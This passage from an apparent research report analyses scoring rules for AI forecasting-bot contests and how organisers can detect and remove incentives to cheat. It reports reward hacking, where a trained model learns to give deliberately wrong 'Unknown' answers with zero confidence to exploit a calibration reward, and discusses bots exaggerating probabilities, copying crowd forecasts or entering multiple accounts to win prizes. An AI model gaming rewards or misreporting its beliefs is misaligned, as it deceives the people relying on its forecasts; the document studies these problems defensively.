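Later projects have mostly kept the Brier score. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes work by Jeen and colleagues, who used the score to train a 120-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 resolved questions. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trains a model that searches for its own evidence, with a reward of 1 minus the Brier score. One reason it gives is that the score is bounded, which makes training less erratic. Because the search is trained too, the model could learn to look up market prices and copy them if they are within reach, since this will usually get a better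 reward.

The log score is harder to use because a single confident mistake can produce an enormous penalty. Some developers therefore cap the penalty by putting a floor under the score, which makes it slightly improper. *AlphaBet* (2026) analyses a version that treats any probability below 0.1% as 0.1%. Because the penalty stops growing at that point, a model can improve its expected score by rounding to certainty whenever its chance of being wrong is below about 0.27%, which is harmless for most purposes. With a floor of 5%, the threshold would rise to about 12.7%, so a model that put the probability of an event at 88% would do better by reporting 100%. Metaculus avoids this by limiting forecasts to 99.9% instead of capping the penalty.

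The clearest experiment on a flawed reward comes from question answering. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained small models to answer a question and state their confidence in the answer. If the reward depends only on how well the confidence matches the result, a model can get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. Adding a reward of 1 for a correct answer removes the problem only if it is large enough. Suppose the model has a chance *p* of being right, reports it honestly, and pays a Brier penalty multiplied by *k*. Its expected reward is

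*p* − *k* × *p*(1 − *p*).

With *k* = 1, the expected score is *p*², so trying to answer is always worthwhile. With *k* = 2, it is *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative whenever *p* is below 50%. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0, so the model does better by giving up on hard questions. The table shows what happened when Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on reading questions with some of the source texts removed.

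| Reward | Correct on easy questions | On medium questions | On hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score, *k* = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and Brier score, *k* = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) had already pointed out that adding a log score to a correctness reward could favour less accurate answers, and here the model learned to exploit the loophole during training. This didn't always happen, as doubling the Brier penalty barely changed the model's accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to almost zero on another.

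A forecaster can't use this trick on a Yes-or-No question, because it has no way to make its answer wrong on purpose. But a model that could decline questions might learn to do something similar under an averaged score by skipping the uncertain ones.

Developers can also select for a flaw through repeated tuning. Metaculus used an automated process to find a prompt that brought GPT-4.1's forecasts closer to the Community Prediction. The new prompt beat the old one on that measure but did worse in the live fall tournament, averaging 2.76 Peer points per question compared with 4.71. Luck could explain a two-point difference over about 350 questions, but the result is still a reason to check whether tuning has improved the forecasts or only the number the developer measures.

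None of these training experiments used a platform's faulty rule, such as an average with the wrong divisor or a squared prize. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same questions, one with the faulty rule and one with a proper score, and compare their forecasts.

### What a model might work out from the rules

Current models can easily do the math behind most of these strategies, so a model that reads a contest's rules could probably find the most advantageous forecast to submit. There is very little evidence on whether it would submit that forecast without being asked.

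The closest experiment is in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which asked four model setups to estimate the probability of a diagnosis from a description of the patient. It used 200 cases from each of four medical datasets and repeated each request five times. One version of the prompt only asked for the probability, and another said that squared error would determine the score. Answers from GPT-5, with either minimal or high reasoning, and from DeepSeek-R1 differed between the two prompts about as much as between repeats of the same prompt. Llama-4 Scout's answers changed considerably more.

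The stable answers are only partly reassuring. Squared error is a proper score, so a model should have kept its answer the same whether it understood the rule perfectly or ignored it. The experiment didn't include a rule that rewards false reports, so it didn't test whether a model would exploit one.

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) tested three models under two different goals as they predicted whether other models would answer 100 mathematics and logic questions correctly. In one condition, their only goal was to be accurate. In the other, they started with a million units of fictional money, bet between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction at even odds, and had instructions to "maximize your final LLMCoin balance". Accuracy was 79.1% without betting and 81.5% with it, which wasn't a significant difference (p = 0.089).

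The models bet more when they were more likely to be right. Their smallest bets won 74% of the time, and bets of at least 40,000 won 99%. But they bet less aggressively than the instruction implied. A bettor who cared only about the expected balance would have bet the maximum on its surest predictions until the money ran out, making about ten maximum bets in the first round alone. Only 170 of the 5,400 bets across all nine runs were for at least 40,000. The models may have been cautious, or they may not have worked out the best strategy. Because they gave Yes-or-No predictions with stakes instead of probabilities, the study can't show whether an incentive changes a stated probability.

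No published experiment appears to have told a language model about a prize that rewards false reports and then measured its probabilities. The simplest version would give the same model identical questions under three rules:

1. A proper score, with payment proportional to the total.
2. A prize for the top three of 30 entrants.
3. A prize pool divided in proportion to the square of each total.

Everything else in the prompt would stay the same, including the rivals' forecasts. Some questions should have a known probability. For example, the model could forecast 50 draws, each from a separate urn with 70 red balls and 30 blue ones, while every rival reports 60% for red. An honest model would report 70% under every rule, even though the most profitable report under the squared prize is about 78%. Real forecasting questions could then show whether any effect also appears when the probability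 is unknown.

The experiment wouldn't have to be large. If repeated answers to the same question typically vary by 5 percentage points, 200 questions are enough to estimate the average change to within about one percentage point.

A model might make bolder forecasts simply because the prompt mentions prizes. A fourth condition could check for this by telling the model that only first place pays. With all 50 questions still to come and every rival at 60%, the model should then move its forecast *towards* theirs, to about 63%. If it became bolder under the squared prize and more cautious here, it would be responding to the incentives, but if it became bolder in both, it probably wouldn't be.

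Even if models turned out to exploit such rules, a bot would first have to know them. The published Metaculus prompt doesn't include them, but a bot with web search could recognise a Metaculus question and look up how the site scores it.

### Innocent causes of the same patterns

A bot whose forecasts stay too close to 50% may be protecting a lead, but more often it caps its forecasts or averages several models that disagree. Sometimes the cause is a technical failure. One bot maker told Metaculus that an expensive model had used up the day's budget after about four questions, and every later forecast silently became 50%.

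Caution can also be the right response to wrongly resolved questions. Paleka and colleagues show that avoiding extreme probabilities can then improve a forecaster's log score. They cite error rates of 1% to 5% for questions resolved by an AI search tool. If 2% of answers are wrong at random, an event that is 99.9% likely has about a 97.9% chance of being recorded as Yes, so a bot that reports 98% is honestly forecasting the recorded answer.

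An overconfident forecaster looks much like one gambling for a prize. One bot maker blamed a poor season on switching halfway through to Claude Opus 4.6, which turned out to be overconfident. Other bots have submitted near-certain forecasts because they mistook an open question for a resolved one. A flawed training method can also make a forecaster overconfident, as it did for Turtel and colleagues.

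The best way to tell these causes apart is to compare the same bot's forecasts under different incentives. An overconfident bot is likely to be overconfident everywhere, including in contests without prizes, while a bot playing for a prize is likely to take more risks when it is behind and fewer when it is well ahead. A single season rarely has enough questions to show this difference, and developers often change their bots partway through.

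A mismatch between a model's stated probabilities and its choices doesn't prove that it is exploiting the score. Yamin and colleagues asked models to give a probability and, in a separate conversation, to choose a diagnosis. The choices contained information about the patient's true condition that the probabilities left out. Adding the choices to the probabilities reduced the error in predicting that condition by about 15% for Llama and about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning. The models had no contest to win, so a stated probability can leave out information that is reflected in a model's choices even when nothing rewards misreporting.

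Closeness to market prices is the most ambiguous pattern, because moving towards a well-informed price is often honest forecasting. Bot makers openly recommend checking prices, and if a bot cites a price in its notes, readers can see where its forecast came from.

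## Choosing contest rules that keep honesty the best strategy

Organisers can rarely prove that a bot is exploiting a score, but they can often remove the incentive to do so. Researchers have proposed several reward rules that keep honest forecasting the best strategy even when only one entrant can win. Most of these rules make the result depend more on luck or cost the organiser more money, which is probably why contests have rarely used them.

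### Drawing a winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues, who proved that a contest without any element of chance can't always make honesty strictly best, also designed one that uses chance. It awards one point for each event by lottery. Every forecast gets a score of 1 minus its Brier score, so 1 is perfect and 0 is the worst possible. With *n* forecasters, each one wins the point with probability

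1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average score of the others)

and whoever has the most points at the end wins the contest. Suppose three forecasters report 90%, 70% and 50%.

| Report | Score if Yes | Chance of the point if Yes | Score if No | Chance of the point if No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | 38.7% | 0.19 | 18.7% |
| 70% | 0.91 | 34.7% | 0.51 | 34.7% |
| 50% | 0.75 | 26.7% | 0.75 | 46.7% |

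If the event happens, the first forecaster's score is 0.16 above the average of the other two, so the first forecaster's chance of winning is a third plus a third of 0.16. The three chances always add up to 100%, because the gaps add up to zero.

If the highest score won, the forecaster who said 70% would never win, because the first forecaster would win on a Yes and the third on a No. In the lottery, someone who believes 70% and reports it has a 34.7% chance of winning the point. Reporting 100% instead lowers that to 31.7%. Honesty is best because the formula divides the forecaster's own proper score by *n* and adds or subtracts only amounts the forecaster can't change. This is also why the formula subtracts the rivals' scores instead of dividing by the total of all the scores. That total depends on the outcome, so dividing by it would distort the incentive.

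Honest reporting gives a bot the best chance of winning each point, but the prize goes to whoever has the most points, so a point matters more when the race is close. Suppose a bot disagrees with its rivals on many questions that depend on one election. If the Republicans win, it will be near the top, and if the Democrats win, it will be too far behind to catch up. Another point can help it win the prize only if the Republicans win, so its best strategy is to answer the remaining election questions as if a Republican win were certain. This incentive disappears when the events are independent, because the outcome of one event is then unrelated to how the race goes on the others.

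Witkowski and colleagues' first version of the lottery, from 2018, also assumed that forecasters' beliefs don't depend on what their rivals report. The later version drops this assumption, so honesty remains best even for a forecaster who thinks a rival knows the answer. It also offers a simpler lottery for correlated events, in which the organiser picks one event at random and gives the whole prize to the winner of that event's draw. Forecasters don't need to collect the most points to win, so correlation does no harm. But with *n* forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*, which is 1.2% with 173 bots, even for a perfect forecaster whose rivals were all completely wrong.

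Both lotteries are easy to run in a spreadsheet, as long as the organiser waits for all the forecasts before making any draws. The lotteries need a score with a fixed minimum and maximum, which rules out the ordinary log score. Metaculus could still use its own version of the log score, because it accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%. But rescaling such a wide range of scores to fit between 0 and 1 would make the lottery even less sensitive to skill. If a question resolved Yes, the gap between the scores for forecasts of 90% and 70% would shrink from 0.08 to 0.04.

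### How much luck the lottery adds

*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) proves that the event lottery needs on the order of *n* log *n* events to reliably pick a nearly best forecaster from a pool of *n*. If everyone were honest, choosing the forecaster with the highest total score would need only on the order of log *n* events.

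To show that the lottery can't do better, the paper uses the example of one perfect forecaster among rivals who are always certain of the wrong answer. The perfect forecaster's chance of each point is only 2/*n*, about twice anyone else's, so over a short contest some lucky rival will probably collect more points. The paper's formula for the minimum number of events in a large field, (*n*/4) × ln *n*, gives 223 events for 173 bots. The spring 2026 Metaculus tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, so it would have met the minimum. Meeting it doesn't mean much, however, because by a direct calculation the perfect forecaster would win a contest of that size only about 9% of the time, even against rivals who are always wrong.

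With more realistic differences in skill, the lottery is close to a random draw. A Brier score 0.05 better than every rival's is a big lead in these contests, but after 297 questions a bot with that lead would win about 0.7% of the time, compared with 0.6% for an average bot. Even in a field of five, it would win only about a third of the time.

The next table uses Frongillo and colleagues' formulas to show how many independent questions *guarantee* that a contest among 173 bots picks a good winner 90% of the time. A winner is good if its average squared distance from the true probabilities is within 0.1 of the best bot's.

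| Rule | Questions that are enough |
|---|---|
| Highest total wins, everyone honest | 1,500 |
| Frongillo and colleagues' alternative | 163,000 |
| Event lottery | 760,000 |

These estimates are conservative. If one bot were 0.1 better than all the others, about 300,000 questions would probably be enough for the lottery, which is still about a thousand times as many as Metaculus asked.

### Favouring high totals without guaranteeing first place

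The alternative in the table comes from online learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program repeatedly chooses among advisers and learns from the results. It holds a single draw at the end, and each forecaster's chance of winning is proportional to

exp(*η* × total score)

where *η* is a number that the organiser chooses. If *η* is zero, everyone has the same chance, and if it is very large, the highest total almost always wins. With a small *η*, one question can move a forecaster only a short way along the exponential curve. Over that distance the curve is almost straight, so the chance of winning is almost linear in the score.

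Because the rule isn't exactly linear, it is only approximately truthful. Frongillo and colleagues proved that forecasters never have a reason to report a probability more than 4*η* from their belief. This limit is also very cautious. In the table below, the third column gives the best report for an average bot that believes 70% when its rivals all forecast 60%. The last column gives the chance of winning for a bot whose Brier score over 297 questions was 0.05 better than each of its 172 rivals'. Both columns are original calculations.

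| *η* | Largest distortion the proof allows | Best report for a belief of 70% | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 1 point | 70.0% | 0.6% |
| 0.05 | 20 points | 70.2% | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 80 points | 70.9% | 10% |
| 0.5 | No limit | 72.6% | 91% |

The first row is the setting behind the guarantee of 163,000 questions, and over 297 questions it is no better than choosing the winner at random. The last row looks much more useful. The proof no longer limits the distortion, but in this example the distortion is under three points and a clear leader nearly always wins. If the lead were only 0.01, the leader's chance of winning would fall to about 2.5%.

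As with Metaculus' old exponential prize formula, adding questions doesn't reduce the reward for risk, but here the organiser can make that reward as small as they like by lowering *η*. Frongillo and colleagues suggest that keeping *η* low also leads developers to waste less effort on modelling their rivals.

Correlated questions make all of this harder. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) allows each event to depend strongly on up to *b* events and only slightly on the rest. For example, a local election might depend mostly on others in the same state. The online-learning rule still works, but the number of events it needs grows with the square of *b*, so it needs a hundred times as many events for groups of ten as for groups of one. If every answer depends on a single hidden cause, no payment rule can reliably find the best forecaster.

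Some organisers use the best forecaster's answer in every round, so they don't need one final winner. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) adapts the event lottery to this case. This version redraws the points after each round and is exactly truthful, even for forecasters who plan many rounds ahead. Over enough rounds, the chosen forecasts are on average almost as good as the best forecaster's. But Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi suspect that any exactly truthful rule will learn more slowly as the number of forecasters grows, much as the original lottery does.

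*WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that no meaningful competition has ever used the event lottery or the online-learning rule, partly because organisers want the same forecasts to produce the same winner every time. It proposes a score with no random element, which compares each forecast with the average forecast of the most accurate rivals instead of with the outcome. If an event with a true probability of 5% happens, a forecaster who said 6% is no longer penalised for bad luck. On 50 questions from a 2023 Astral Codex Ten contest with 1,683 forecasters, this score predicted people's accuracy on other questions better than the ordinary Brier score.

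There is better evidence that the proposal finds skilled forecasters than that it keeps them honest. Srinivasan and colleagues proved that honesty can be an equilibrium if the organiser scores forecasts against the true probabilities, but they have no such proof for the estimate they use in practice. The proposal can also penalise a bot for having better information. In the earlier example, a bot finds a court filing and moves to 95% while its rivals stay at 60%. If the event happens, that bot gets a penalty of 0.12 for being far from its rivals, while a bot that said 60% gets none. If bots could see the crowd forecast, copying it would be even more profitable than it is now.

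An organiser with only two evenly matched contestants may not need any of these rules, since Monroe and colleagues found that both would probably be roughly honest without them.

### Paying in proportion to the score

The simplest rule that keeps honesty the best strategy is to pay every forecaster a fixed amount for each point of a proper score, without picking a winner. Forecasters then maximise their expected pay by maximising their expected score. Because their pay doesn't depend on rivals' results, they also have no reason to keep information secret.

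But this leaves very little money for each forecast. With 173 bots, 297 questions and $50,000, the organiser can promise 97 cents for a perfect forecast and proportionally less for others. A bot that says 50% to everything would earn $217, and improving its Brier score by 0.05 would earn it $14 more over the whole season. Sempere and Lawsen point out that forecasters have little reason to work hard if pay hardly depends on accuracy, but have a reason to gamble if pay rises too steeply with it. The organiser could pay only for beating a forecast of 50%, but some totals would then be negative. Since the organiser can't easily collect money from the losers, those totals would become zero, which would again give forecasters some protection when a gamble fails.

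A single big prize also has practical advantages. Witkowski and colleagues note that making one payment costs less than making many, and that a contest like the Netflix Prize would hardly have attracted so much attention without its $1,000,000.

With a fixed pool, the amount per point has to depend on how well everyone did. Dividing the pool in proportion to total scores doesn't keep honesty the best strategy, for the same reason as in the lottery. Instead, an organiser can turn each forecaster's chance of winning the lottery into a share of the pool. Each forecaster starts with an equal share, which rises or falls with the gap between their average score and everyone else's. If the three forecasters in the first example shared $300 and the event happened, they would get $116, $104 and $80. The payments always add up to the pool, none is negative, and the only luck is in the outcomes themselves.

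Metaculus could do the same with Peer scores, which also add up to zero. But a Peer score can be as low as about −690 on a single question, so to rule out negative payments, Metaculus could pay only about a seventh of a cent per point. At that rate, GreeneiBot2, which won the spring tournament with 5,442 points, would have earned less than $8 more than an average bot.

Every version that pays people just for entering also gives them a reason to open extra accounts. An operator who enters the same bot twice nearly doubles their share of the pool or, in a lottery, their chance of winning. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) notes that paying each person separately by their own score has the same problem and also doesn't balance the organiser's budget.

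### Making entrants stake money

Lambert, Langford and colleagues, in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, solve both problems by having the entrants put up the money. Each entrant submits a forecast and a stake, and after the event their profit is

stake × (own score − average score of all entrants, weighted by stake).

The profits and losses cancel out, so the organiser pays nothing. Because the scores lie between 0 and 1, nobody can lose more than their stake. If the three forecasters each stake $10 and the event happens, the first makes $1.07, the second makes $0.27 and the third loses $1.33.

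When all stakes are equal, the wagering rule is very close to a Peer score. It includes the forecaster's own score in the average, which only shrinks every result by the same proportion, and it uses a bounded score instead of the log score. The important difference is that the wagering rule weights each account by the money it stakes.

Suppose the first forecaster splits the $10 between two accounts and reports 90% from both. Each account makes $0.53, so the total is unchanged. If one account instead reports 10% to drag down the average, the other account's profit rises to $1.20, but the account reporting 10% loses $2.80. The forecaster loses $1.60 overall instead of making $1.07. On a leaderboard with Peer scores, the bad account's losses would not have hurt the forecaster.

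*An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (Lambert et al., 2014) proves that this is essentially the only balanced rule that treats entrants alike, scales with the stakes and gives no advantage to multiple accounts. The proof assumes that people don't change their beliefs when they see what others do. That is a strong assumption in a betting contest because an entrant who thinks the others are better informed should expect to lose money and therefore stay out. Entrants with more money also have more influence, and in some places the contest may count as gambling.

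The rule doesn't stop copying. Chen, Devanur and colleagues observed in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* that an entrant who can see the other forecasts can guarantee a profit by choosing any forecast within a certain range. In the example, where the rivals forecast 90% and 50%, the forecaster who says 70% makes $0.27 whether or not the event happens, and any forecast between about 64% and 73% also makes money either way. The organiser should therefore keep all forecasts sealed until entries close. Chen and colleagues also suggest that a different rule could let the organiser collect the guaranteed profit instead.

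### Paying for a better group forecast

The rules that compare forecasters with each other give them no reason to share what they know. Sempere and Lawsen propose a collaborative score, where lower is better. It is a weighted sum of the forecaster's own Brier score and the group forecast's, minus a multiple of the score of a starting forecast made by the organiser.

In the court filing example, suppose the 19 other forecasters are at 60%, the group forecast is a simple average, and both weights are 1. Before the subtraction, the bot expects a total penalty of about 0.21 if it keeps the filing secret, but only 0.095 if it shares the filing and everyone moves to 95%.

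Sempere and Lawsen call this score proper, but that isn't quite true if the rivals ignore the filing, because the bot can then improve the group forecast by exaggerating its own. Its best report is 96.7%. This distortion is small, but it becomes much larger if the organiser pays only for improving the group forecast. Under that rule, someone who submits the group's average earns nothing, but a forecaster who believes 62% when 19 others say 60% would have to report 100% to move the average to 62%. To avoid this, the organiser can let each new forecast replace the group forecast instead of averaging it in, which is roughly how some automated prediction markets work.

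The collaborative score also has to set each forecaster's payment directly. If it only determines how a fixed pool is divided, a better group forecast raises everyone's score equally and nobody's share rises. But paying scores directly means the organiser can't know the total cost in advance, which Sempere and Lawsen admit makes the idea unattractive to funders.

In *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022), the client who wants the forecast bears this cost. Forecasters bet against each other as in Lambert and colleagues' rule, and the client adds a payment that depends on how much the group forecast improved on the client's own. But the market divides that payment in proportion to each forecaster's score and stake, which means dividing by a total that depends on the outcome. This can again reward false reports, so the client's payment probably weakens the incentive for honesty.

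A simpler option is to pay a selected group according to the accuracy of its joint forecast. Its members then benefit from sharing information with each other. But in a group of 20, each person gets only a twentieth of the reward for their own hard work.

### When reputation is the real prize

All of these rules assume that forecasters want the reward the organiser controls. Sempere and Lawsen object that if a high rank is worth more than the prize money, prizes that reward honest forecasts won't stop people from gambling for rank. An entrant can also join many contests and publicise only the good results. This objection is especially strong for AI companies, which already enter bots in the Metaculus Cup for no money.

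Changing how forecasters are ranked only partly helps. Witkowski and colleagues suggest ranking them by the number of event lotteries they win, so that honesty remains the best strategy for anyone who only wants to rank as high as possible. But if the organiser also publishes the ordinary scores, journalists and companies will sort by those instead. If the organiser withholds those scores, readers get a ranking determined mostly by luck.

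Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping the winners anonymous, though prizes might then have to be larger to attract people. Anonymity is also hard to enforce, because a company knows what its bot forecast and can work out the bot's score once the questions resolve, then find the matching line in the table. Anonymity also defeats the purpose of a leaderboard like ForecastBench.

Bands are a better compromise. The organiser could put every bot whose score is statistically indistinguishable from the leader's in a top band and list them alphabetically. A bot would then gain nothing by finishing slightly ahead of another in the same band, so bots in the middle of a band would have little reason to gamble. Bots just below a boundary still would. A bot that expects to finish one standard error below the boundary has a 16% chance of crossing it, and doubling the spread of its possible scores raises that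 to 31%. A bot one standard error above the boundary would do better to keep that spread small. Readers also learn less from bands than from a full ranking, but they learn little from a ranking that separates bots by less than the margin of error.

For a large bot tournament, the most practical combination is probably to divide the money by equal shares and score gaps, limit operators to one paid entry, and publish bands. The table compares the rules. None of the rules stops entrants from copying the crowd, so the table has no column for it and organisers still need a hidden period. If they score forecasts over time, they also still need to average over the scheduled length.

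| Rule | Stops distortion for rank or prizes? | Stops extra accounts? | Removes the reason to hide information? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total wins | No | No | No | Rewards gambling |
| Event lottery | Yes, if events are independent | No | No | Mostly luck in a large field |
| Lottery on one random event | Yes | No | No | Nobody's chance exceeds 2/*n* |
| Online-learning draw | Nearly, if *η* is small | No | No | The leader can lose |
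| Comparison with the best rivals | Not proven | No | Partly | Punishes original insight |
| Fixed payment per point | Yes | No | Yes | Small rewards, uncertain total |
| Equal shares plus score gaps | Yes | No | No | Small rewards |
| Wagering | Yes | Yes | No | Entrants risk their own money |
| Collaborative score, paid directly | Nearly | No | Yes | Uncertain total |
| Anonymous winners | Only if names stay secret | Partly | Partly | Readers can't see who did well |
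| Bands | Except near a boundary | Partly | Partly | Less detail for readers |

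## Testing a leaderboard before and after it opens

An organiser can combine these rules in many ways, and no proof covers most of the combinations, so the practical way to check one is to try to cheat it. Before the contest opens, the organiser can simulate it with forecasters who follow each cheating strategy and measure what they gain. Once the contest is running, signs of the same strategies may appear in the logs, but honest bots produce many of the same patterns.

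### Replaying an old season

The test starts with stored forecasts from a finished season. The organiser picks one bot, treats its forecasts as honest, and creates a twin that has the same information but follows a strategy. The honest bot goes into the old field first, and the organiser applies the new rules and records its rank, prize and accuracy. Then the twin takes its place. (Entering both at once would muddle the result, because each would affect the other's score.)

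| Strategy | What the twin does | Fault that a gain would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggeration | Multiplies the log odds of every forecast by 1.5 | Rewards false reports |
| One scenario | Forecasts as if one party had already won the election | Rewards false reports |
| Copying | Submits the crowd's forecast as soon as it appears | Doesn't measure own skill |
| Late entry | Runs the same research at the last permitted moment | Doesn't measure own skill |
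| Selective answering | Skips questions likely to worsen its average | Doesn't measure own skill |
| Several entries | Enters five slightly different versions and reports the best | Doesn't measure own skill |

Replaying the real outcomes is a good way to catch programming errors, but each question has only one real outcome, so a twin that exaggerates may win by luck. For the main test of false reports, the organiser should draw new outcomes thousands of times, using the honest bot's forecasts as the true probabilities. This matches the definition of a proper score, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score, by its own beliefs, when it reports those beliefs. Accuracy is then the average squared distance between a report and the true probability. Real bots are never this well informed, so it is worth repeating the test with the true probability halfway between the bot's forecast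 and the field's forecast.

The simulator itself needs a test with known answers, and any mismatch means it has a bug. One such test comes from Sempere and Lawsen, in which an event has a 60% chance of happening halfway through a question and can't happen later. If the platform divides the accumulated score by the time up to resolution, reporting 75% should get an expected Brier score of 0.150, better than the 0.168 for an honest 60%. If it divides by the scheduled length, the honest report should get 0.120, better than the 0.131 for reporting 75%.

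The organiser should test each strategy at more than one strength. In Sempere and Lawsen's Yes-or-No contest, the more sophisticated exaggerators always distorted one answer out of ten. The paper notes that choosing how many to distort might have worked better, but doesn't explore this. A developer would, so the organiser should have a computer search for the most effective version. The organiser should also test each strategy with different proportions of the field using it, such as a tenth and a half, because rivals may change their behaviour. For example, when more entrants copy the crowd, the crowd's forecast gets worse and copying earns less.

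Running today's language models on old questions is riskier than using stored forecasts, because the models may have learned the outcomes. Even a model that hasn't learned them may have an advantage if its training data is more recent. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, found no sign that Claude Opus 5 was using knowledge of outcomes when answering replayed questions. But the model's training data ended closer to the question dates than some rivals' did, which could have made its searches more targeted. Twins built on the same model share this advantage, so it mostly cancels out when their scores are compared.

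### How large a gain to accept

No contest will pass every test, so the organiser has to decide in advance how large a gain is tolerable. Otherwise, they may be tempted to call any gain small after seeing the results. One reasonable limit is that no false report may raise expected prize money by more than 5%. In the earlier example of a forecaster who believes 70% against rivals at 60%, Metaculus' squared prize would pass with 300 independent questions, where exaggerating adds 4%, but fail with 50, where it adds 48%. A reasonable limit for copying is that a bot with no information of its own shouldn't finish in the top quarter.

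Simulated seasons are cheap. With 20,000 of them, the organiser can measure a 10% chance of winning to within about 0.4 percentage points. Real questions are what contests lack. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared its bot team with its Pros on 99 questions, and the 95% confidence interval extended 3.6 points either side of the result. That implies a standard deviation of about 18 points per question, from which it is easy to work out what a longer contest would achieve:

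| Independent questions | Margin of error on the gap between two such teams |
|---|---|
| 99 | 3.6 points |
| 300 | 2.1 points |
| 1,270 | 1.0 point |
| 19,000 | 0.26 points |

The last row is the size of the gap Wilson reported for the summer. The change since spring was also far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.784).

Linked questions count for less. If questions come in groups of *m*, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of *r*, then *n* questions are worth about

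*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. For example, 300 questions in groups of five with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 136. The correlation should be between score *differences*, since two entrants who both find a question hard haven't learned anything about which of them is better. When estimating a confidence interval from the results, the organiser should resample whole groups instead of single questions.

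This doesn't account for a cause that all the groups share, such as a stock-market crash, because one season contains only one version of it. The organiser has to add the shared cause to the simulation by first drawing a hidden event, then shifting the probabilities of many questions to reflect it.

### What to record during the season

For each forecast, the log should hold the exact time, the version of the bot's code, the standings visible at that moment, and every price or crowd forecast the bot could have seen. Even 274 bots answering 300 questions produce only about 82,000 final forecasts, so storage is not a problem. Organisers are most likely to neglect the prices, which are hard to reconstruct later. ForecastBench has both the price it shows entrants and the price on the due date, but Dominus still couldn't tell which one outside teams had used, because those teams don't publish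 what they put in their prompts.

Metaculus already keeps similar records. For its *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey*, it merged developers' answers with the final leaderboard and logs of each bot's behaviour. The same logs could support at least four checks for exploits, though all of them give false alarms.

**Distance from the crowd.** The simplest check counts forecasts within half a percentage point of a price. That threshold is arbitrary, and according to Dominus, widening it steeply raises the apparent rate of copying. The check should exclude near-certain questions, since everyone agrees on them. It is most useful when the displayed price is out of date. Suppose the page shows 36% but the live price has moved to 48%. If independent forecasts typically fall within 15 points of the old price, only about one in 40 will land within half a point of it by chance. A bot that does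 so ten times in 40 has almost certainly copied the old price. Rounding makes coincidences more common, especially if forecasts and prices both tend to be multiples of five. A bot that matches the *live* price may have copied it, or it may have read the same news as the traders.

**Changes just after the crowd's forecast appears.** If updates after the reveal affect the score, the organiser can measure how much of the gap to the crowd's forecast a bot closes in the next hour. A bot that moves from 50% to 65% when the crowd is at 70% has closed three quarters of the gap. But the bot may have made a scheduled update at that time, or news may have arrived. Choosing the hour of the reveal at random for each question largely solves this, because a bot that isn't reacting to the crowd shouldn't tend to move more after the reveal than before it. The check is unnecessary if the platform uses a spot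 score taken at the reveal.

**Similarity between accounts.** Two accounts with one owner may make the same mistakes, so this check compares how each account's forecasts differ from the crowd's. With 173 bots there are 14,878 pairs, and a test that wrongly flags one pair in a thousand would flag about 15. Honest bots also resemble each other more than honest people do, because so many of them run on the same few models. Metaculus' in-house bots share a prompt but use different models, so the organiser can use them to measure how similar two bots become through common components alone. Shared payment details are much better evidence of common ownership than shared forecasting errors.

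**Calibration near a prize.** The organiser can check whether bots make more extreme forecasts when they rank just below a prize cutoff and more cautious ones when they rank just above it. If a bot reports 78% when it believes 70%, it takes about 220 such forecasts to detect the exaggeration reliably, and few bots will make that many at one probability in a season. Pooling many bots provides more forecasts but creates another source of false alarms, because overconfident bots have more variable scores and so rank near the top more often. The organiser should at least compare each bot's forecasts near a prize cutoff with that bot's forecasts at other times.

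None of these checks is accurate enough to justify disqualifying a bot automatically. Suppose 5 of 173 bots break a rule, and a check catches four of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. About eight of the twelve flagged bots would have broken no rule. The organiser should therefore respond to a flag by questioning the developer or asking them to rerun the bot on its stored inputs.

### Publishing more than a rank

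Readers can't judge a score without knowing what very simple strategies would have scored, so the organiser should enter a few itself. The most important is a pure copier. An entrant that always says 50% is also useful, as is an unchanged bot from last season, which shows whether rivals have improved. The table should list these reference entries, but the field average should exclude them, or they will change everyone's Peer scores. Metaculus also publishes a separate ranking in which its in-house bots compete only with each other.

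The organiser should publish a confidence interval with every score. The spring winner's interval ran from 15.2 to 22.6 and the tenth-placed bot's from 9.2 to 18.6. These intervals overlap, but the winner could still be the better bot. Since the bots answered many of the same questions, the organiser can subtract one bot's score from the other's on each shared question and give an interval for the difference, which is usually narrower.

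The table also has to account for the number of entries. If all 173 spring bots had been equally skilled, with independent luck and a standard error of about 2.2 points, which is typical of the top ten, the leader would still have scored about 6 points above its true level on average. In its comparison with humans, Metaculus avoids this bias by choosing the ten-bot team using questions that the Pros didn't answer and then scoring the team on the 99 that they did, so the luck that got a bot selected doesn't count towards its result. By this method, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, worse than teams of two to ten bots, which scored around −2.

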